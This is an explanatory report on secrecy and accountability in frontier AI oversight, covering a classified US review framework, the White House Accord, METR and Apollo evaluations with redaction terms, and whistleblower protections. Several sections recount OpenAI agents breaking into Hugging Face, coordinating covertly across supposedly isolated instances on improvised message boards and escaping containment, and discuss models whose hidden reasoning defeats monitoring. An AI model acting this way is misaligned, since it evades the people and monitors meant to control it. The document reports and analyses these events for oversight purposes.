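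The complaint also claims that secrecy hinders outside evaluators. By the end of August, OpenAI and two groups of evaluators had published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators do not know whether the government's review tests for the same kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or overlook a gap. But they might not learn this even if the framework were published, because the tests are part of the classified benchmark, which Protect Democracy has not asked to see.

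These are a plaintiff's claims about likely harms, and the complaint does not identify a company that lost a sale or missed out on partner status because of the secrecy. Such a company would be hard to find, because a business that does not know the criteria cannot show that it met them.

### Which parts need to be secret

Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. Security concerns justify classifying the benchmark's tests. If the government published them, attackers would learn which dangerous skills they don't cover and could look for models that have those skills. A lab could also train its model to score just below the threshold. These concerns apply to some other parts of the program more than to others.

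| Part of the program | The government's position | Would publication show what the government does not test? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified under the order | Yes |
| Text of the framework | Unclassified, according to an official in August; withheld in October, partly on national security grounds | Only where it describes the tests |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld on security and commercial grounds | No, but attackers would learn who has early access |
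| Criteria for choosing partners | Unpublished | No |
| Legal authority | Withheld as privileged | No |
| GOLD EAGLE's terms for companies | Unpublished | No |

Security is a separate argument for hiding the partners' names. A criminal who cannot get a powerful model from a lab might steal a partner's password instead, and a published list would show whom to target. The government could still publish its criteria for choosing partners while keeping their names secret. Companies could then apply, and reporters could ask whether the government favors its friends.

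The framework may contain details that would help an attacker, such as where the agencies keep the models they test. FOIA requires an agency to remove such details and release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. The government claims it cannot separate anything, which would mean all seven pages are too sensitive to publish. Yet the order already outlines the framework. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

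The argument that the text is still changing is weaker, because the European Commission published drafts of its Code of Practice while its experts were still rewriting them. The companies at the White House could read and react to the draft framework, so in practice the secrecy only prevented those who were not invited from doing the same.

Secret rules are also unlikely to make labs more candid. A lab may tell the government more if the government promises to keep the lab's answers private, but the government can make that promise publicly. The EU's confidentiality rule is public, and labs can cite it if officials break it. A lab outside the US framework cannot know what protection it would get by joining.

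The framework may depend less on labs' candor than the Frontier Model Forum does, because the agencies can test a model themselves. But 30 days of testing will not uncover everything the lab learned in months of training, such as how often the model tried to get around its restrictions. One of the more important facts the seven pages might contain is whether the agencies ask labs to disclose such things.

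### The White House Accord

Trump has published a different agreement with the labs. On September 29, 2026, he signed a voluntary accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump posted the text on Truth Social that day. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its full title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, both members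 of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend) and to give the staff who oversee the models enough authority to stop them from hacking other systems. Each company will also hire an independent auditor to check whether these controls work and set up a board committee to review reports from its internal and external auditors. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

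The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", the same phrase Chatham House uses to explain why people obey its Rule. The Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The September text also had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some after meeting with the administration's AI task force, and that the White House published them on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

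Neither the Associated Press nor Duball mentions any duty to publish the auditors' findings. In Bovens's terms, the forum that judges each company is its own board. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so it has more power over a lab than any participant in the Senate forums had. But directors have a duty to shareholders, and a report that alarms the public could hurt the share price.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to some of its internal work and presented these embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible, and readers can check it by comparing OpenAI's description of the program with the text of the Accord that Trump posted. If OpenAI announced that it had complied with the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models,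 only the government and the companies that have seen the framework could judge whether that was true.

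## What outside evaluators may see and publish

The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House Accord will depend on those companies for access to unreleased models and internal records. Evaluators who already do such work accept limits on what they examine and publish in exchange for access that no other outsider has.

A lab that shows confidential material to outside evaluators gains expert criticism and some credibility. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public.

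The evaluator in the best-documented cases of 2026 is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It takes no payment from labs for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the labs' money, though it still needs their permission.

Labs also take a risk when they share confidential information with evaluators. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but labs have some reason to worry about whether evaluators can keep their information secure.

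METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, shows how outside evaluators usually get access to confidential information in exchange for letting companies decide how much of it they can publish. According to the report, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose before it wrote the public version.

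### Six days at OpenAI

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A week later METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

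METR and OpenAI agreed to an investigation on July 29. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also describes the terms of the investigation.

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The investigators had no mandate to check the claim about June 26, and nearly all the records they read came from the last week of the period.

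The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what the agents were thinking and whether they hid what they did. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. Three other questions from the proposal were left out:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
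- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how the behavior arose in training

Answers to those questions would best help someone predict the next incident. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. The investigators had planned to spend two days on its premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. It may have done so partly because METR was free to tell readers about the gap. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI attested that it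 had removed nothing from them.

The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. People outside the company had read the records behind these findings, whereas OpenAI's first announcement would have been hard for anyone to check.

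The investigators read only part of the transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators relied on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to go through them. About 5% of the agents in the incident had been running the same model. METR noticed no case of its AI assistants lying in their analysis, but warned that it could not rule this out.

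METR did not get all the access it had proposed. It could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had encrypted and withdrawn from its own researchers too. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request data and trust the company's account of how it had assembled the data.

The contract let OpenAI redact any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

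### What happened outside the agreed dates

Within two weeks, other researchers had found more. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on September 9 that they had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had written the posts and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had taken steps to cut off the agents' access. If so, at least some of the activity probably predated the period METR was allowed to investigate.

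Blumenthal also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. METR gives a milder but compatible account, in which OpenAI chose the dates, nearly all the data covered one week, and OpenAI was forthcoming about that week.

The German posts were consistent with METR's report. METR had said that it had not examined whether the incident was part of a pattern, and that OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards since at least May. OpenAI had said something similar in a conference talk. A careful reader could therefore tell that there was more to find, but not where to look. The outside researchers found the German posts because they were on a public website. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found similar posts on its internal systems.

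Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He also asked whether it had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, why it had limited the period, and whether it had given them data about the German site. He wanted answers by September 24. This is the kind of questioning Bovens expects from an accountability forum. Blumenthal could ask most of these questions because METR had negotiated the right to describe the terms. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the incident to the Senate on September 30.

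The letter also raises a limit that a better contract would not remove. The investigation depended on reading the agents' written reasoning. Blumenthal noted that safety researchers, including some who had worked on the investigation, had warned that technical changes in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, could make such investigations harder. If a model no longer writes its reasoning down, an evaluator may get every transcript and still not learn why the model acted as it did.

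### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's work at Anthropic lasted longer. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

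METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can see one of the calculations behind the estimate. It uses Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

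METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

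Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If the company has found ways for AI to speed up research, publishing them would help every rival go faster, which Dario Amodei warned against in his September essay. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and METR can say little about how much of the removed evidence was dangerous rather than merely valuable.

Readers can still learn that people with no financial stake in Anthropic saw the internal evidence and thought the acceleration was real, and that Anthropic broadly agrees with them. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. At 1.3 times the old rate, a year's work produces what used to take about 16 months; at 3 times, it produces what used to take three years. A government deciding how quickly it needs new safeguards would plan very differently for those two cases. The published index calculation gives little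 basis for choosing between them, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Full publication might not have settled the question, but it would have let other researchers try to work out the answer.

Cotra had argued against this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing for herself and not for METR. She says evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers need not trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. One of her reasons, which bears on the Frontier Model Forum, is that labs learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is "very tough socially and legally". A private program for sharing evidence between labs has been tried, and it is very difficult in practice. If she is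 right, a redaction that keeps useful evidence from the public also keeps it from the other labs' safety teams.

The Hugging Face report did well by her standard, because she thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The Anthropic assessment did worse even though METR had spent 11 weeks on it instead of six days, so generous access for an evaluator does not guarantee that the public will see more.

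### Two versions of one risk report

METR's work also produced unusually direct evidence about Anthropic's candor. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a private version. METR could compare what the company wrote for the public with what it wrote in confidence on the same subject at about the same time.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly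 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but a figure below 2 sounded reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

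Anthropic expressed more doubt in a document that it expected few people to read, which is better evidence for the defenders of confidentiality than anything from the Senate forums or the track-two dialogues. The effect was small and may have an innocent explanation, since people often drop qualifications when they shorten a text for a general audience. But while the doubt stayed in the private version, the public had a firmer statement than the company's own analysis supported. Readers learned of the doubt in November, and only because METR had the right to publish a review.

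### A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR assessment. The company refused on December 4. White (2026) writes for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the omitted material is highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She concedes that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

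Byrne wrote back the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by December 11. Byrne (2026) points out in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that a good reason not to publish something may not be a good reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it secret. A committee of politicians can leak, and its members may lack the expertise to interpret raw research data. But Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR, whose staff could also leak it. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need to explain why a nonprofit it chose can see the evidence but a legislature can't.

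Byrne could make this demand because METR had told readers that evidence was missing. If METR had published the same estimate without the statement about redactions, the committee might not have known that a fuller version existed.

### Employee-level access

In September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Altman then said on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

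Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face.

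OpenAI moved more cautiously. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 22 the company published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. When the problem is a hole in a monitoring system, this resembles the 90 days that security researchers give software companies. The approach fits less well if an assessor finds that training has taught a model to deceive, because nobody knows how long a repair would take or whether it would work.

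On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and saved copies of models from different stages of training. Each organization has its own subject:

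- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It has six people and four months.
- **Goodfire** will analyze the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitors.
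- **Transluce** will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, this will take six weeks.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that the program does not provide employee-level access, but he considers the four organizations good choices and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily.

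The critics are right that an outside evaluator's access differs from an employee's. An employee who notices something odd in one project can often ask a colleague about another. METR may set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the one training run. If its staff see signs that the model learned a bad behavior in an earlier run, they can report the suspicion, but they would need OpenAI's agreement to investigate it. The Hugging Face investigation also allowed considerable freedom within limits the lab had set.

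On the other hand, a narrow question can be easier to answer. An evaluator allowed to look at everything for 11 weeks can still produce an estimate that ranges from 1.3 to 3. Apollo has four specific claims to test, including that training did not reward models for subverting oversight and that the models have not attempted this during internal use. If it finds one of the claims false, OpenAI will have difficulty dismissing the result as a matter of interpretation.

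### Terms that preserve some accountability

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to discuss the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of METR's two investigations.

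| | Hugging Face investigation | Assessment of Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | 11 weeks | Four months |
| What the lab may have removed | Any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether the lab removed something important that the text does not describe | Whether the lab removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

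A right to announce redactions discourages them only if the lab dislikes the announcement. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence even though this meant accepting a prominent statement that it was missing. The statement led to some bad press for the company and two letters from a parliamentary committee. If a lab cares more about its secrets than about such consequences, the right lets readers know that evidence is missing but doesn't let them see more of it.

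The rule against redacting findings for being unfavorable is harder to enforce. A lab that wants to hide an embarrassing number can usually find a commercial reason to keep it confidential. OpenAI's protocols provide for oversight and dispute resolution, which could help if whoever settles disputes is independent of the company.

Apollo's agreement treats conversations with OpenAI's staff differently from documents. For example, if an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in March, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer said.

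This reverses the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Here the employer controls the information. One advantage is that an attested statement commits OpenAI, which can't later dismiss it as one engineer's misunderstanding. The arrangement may also reassure staff that a careless remark won't be published. But an engineer with bad news might reasonably prefer the Chatham House Rule, especially a month after OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Under Apollo's terms, asking the company to attest to a damaging remark reveals that someone made it.

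### The next invitation

Evaluators also have a reason to soften their reports that has nothing to do with contracts. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in after the next serious incident. METR wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims. It also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's emphasis and tone. Readers cannot tell how the report would have differed without these concerns. Few auditors admit to such pressure, and METR deserves credit for doing so.

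METR's record with Anthropic suggests that criticism does not always end a relationship. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic still gave METR broader access later in the year, and METR criticized the August report as well.

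One evaluator's experience with one lab is weak evidence, however. METR is also unusually hard to drop because it is well known and well funded, and a lab that stopped inviting it would have to explain why. A lab might drop a smaller organization without explanation. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is sensible, but an organization that exists to study unreleased models depends on the labs for access to them, even if its funding comes from elsewhere.

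Commercial ties can complicate this further. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but other evaluators may hope to receive one. OpenAI's protocols partly address this problem by including disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

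Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can tell which of them are competent and which are too friendly. This would work least well where labs redact the most. Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits mandatory. If labs had to admit auditors, an evaluator would be less likely to lose access over a harsh report, provided that labs could not choose their own auditors.

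## What lab employees may disclose

Labs, evaluators and regulators learn about most failures from the employees who notice them. Employees' contracts largely determine what they may disclose, and some terms still bind them after they leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was "likely worth millions of dollars" (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

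Vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned. Many people at OpenAI received more of their pay in equity than in salary. Their onboarding paperwork said they would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days of leaving, but few thought much about that line. They saw the full terms of the release only when they were leaving, and refusing to sign could then cost them years of pay.

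Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell why a former employee stayed silent. A safety researcher who left with a polite farewell might have been satisfied with OpenAI's work or might have been protecting her savings.

The day after Piper's story appeared, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was changing its exit documents, and that he had not known about the provision. Later that month the company released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI may never have carried out the threat to take back equity, but people who signed could not have known that it wouldn't.

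OpenAI kept another kind of leverage over employees, who can sell their equity only in sales the company organizes. It could hurt a critic by leaving her out of one. When several senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would give up this power, it repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, which did not answer the question. In another letter, Warren and Trahan asked Altman about the company's whistleblower protections to help them judge whether "federal intervention may be necessary".

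OpenAI's ordinary confidentiality rules also remained in force. A former employee could now call the company reckless, but she could still get into trouble for publishing the test result that had convinced her.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about this problem, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

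1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
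4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle drew the strongest objection, that it would license employees to leak trade secrets. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that it would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that some of what they know is dangerous to publish. The signatories had anticipated part of this by accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should try an anonymous channel first once a good one existed. But an employee would still decide for herself whether that channel had failed. She might also be unable to explain a risk without revealing a secret, for example if the danger came from a new training method.

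Achiam also warned that colleagues would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they feared reading about those meetings later. This is the usual argument that confidentiality encourages candor, applied within a single company. It is plausible, and a safety team that nobody confides in can't do much. But the argument also gives managers a reason to treat any outspoken employee as a threat.

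OpenAI responded that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met only part of the second principle, because a hotline to the company does not reach a regulator or an independent expert.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the whistleblowers for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was that Microsoft had reportedly released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft at first denied this and later acknowledged it. Platformer noted that the whistleblowers' confidentiality agreements might explain why they said so little. The public therefore had to judge their complaint about secrecy without seeing the information being withheld.

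### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, under which labs report serious incidents to the state, has also given some employees a limited legal right to warn. A lab may not use a rule or contract to stop these employees from disclosing certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, and it may not punish them for doing so.

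The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk" or that the lab has broken SB 53 itself. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A violation of SB 53 is often easier to show. The law forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, so an engineer who knows that her lab skipped a test it had promised to run may be able to report that without predicting a disaster.

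Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure.

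These rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They leave out contractors, as well as a salesperson or data-center technician who discovers a danger. They do not protect anyone who goes to a reporter, an outside evaluator or another lab. So the law gives little protection to the employees who handle cooperation between labs, unless they also take their concerns to a manager or the government.

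An older California law protects employees in general, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal, and building a dangerous AI model is often legal. A lawsuit that Devin Kim filed in June 2026 against his former employer, Elon Musk's xAI, and its parent SpaceX shows one way to try to get around this limit. Kim alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. SB 53's protections had not yet taken effect. The claims remain allegations, but if Kim's account is accurate, employees can face retaliation even when they raise concerns inside the company.

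The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report to regulators, Congress or their superiors. They could report a substantial danger even if nobody had broken a law, and companies could not make them waive that right. The bill would not give them a general right to tell the press or an outside evaluator. It has not become law and will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless the current one passes it.

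### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also been involved in it. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

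Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems "monitorable", meaning that people can still read a model's reasoning. If a design that hides the reasoning performs better, a lab that rejects it alone may fall behind, so labs have a reason to commit together. To do that, their staff need to discuss future designs, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. A joint promise to avoid a design could also raise the same antitrust problems as a coordinated slowdown.

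OpenAI initially said that the three safety researchers it fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 8 the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and gave further details on X. OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

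| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the firings | An investigation found repeated violations of policies on sensitive information | The stated reasons were pretexts; Balesni believes the company punished them for putting safety before its near-term interests |
| Korbak and METR | No details | OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but talking to METR was his job |
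| Balesni's work with other companies | No details | Senior leaders knew of the work; he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing materials |
| Wang and an executive's email | No details | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to end it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| The rules | Clear | For the Hugging Face investigation, still being written as the work went on |

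OpenAI's statements leave some doubt about METR's part in the firings. Forlini reports that the company did not link them to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) paraphrases the company as telling NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

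Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

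Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely. Their deletion also destroys evidence that could have cleared the three researchers. OpenAI had reason to be wary, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The Information had also published a story on September 1 about how hard the company's Astra model might be to monitor. The researchers deny being the source of the story and say they had no motive to leak it, because it damaged their attempt to get labs to agree on limits.

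### What the public record cannot settle

Outsiders can't tell whether the materials Balesni shared still contained secrets after he edited them. He and OpenAI may sincerely disagree. A researcher might remove a model's name and technical specifications, while a manager thinks a rival could still learn from the remaining description what OpenAI plans to build. To settle this, someone would have to compare the edited materials with the originals and with the policy in force at the time.

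The record also does not show what Korbak told METR, what his managers had approved, or whether OpenAI tolerated similar conduct from employees with different views. The researchers may have broken a written rule that people had long ignored, and OpenAI may have started enforcing it because it was worried about leaks. That would fit both the company's claim that its policies were clear and the researchers' claim that they followed the working norms of the time.

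In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner has said that he shared a document on safety measures with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive, and that the company thought it still contained confidential information. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he says he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. The case resembles the one Balesni describes, and the evidence for it also comes mainly from the person who lost his job.

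OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without repeating the secrets or violating the three fired researchers' privacy, but it could show the evidence to someone independent. Constantin writes that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI on October 29 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by November 13. As members of the minority, they could not issue a subpoena on their own. If the researchers sued, a court could order both sides to produce their records.

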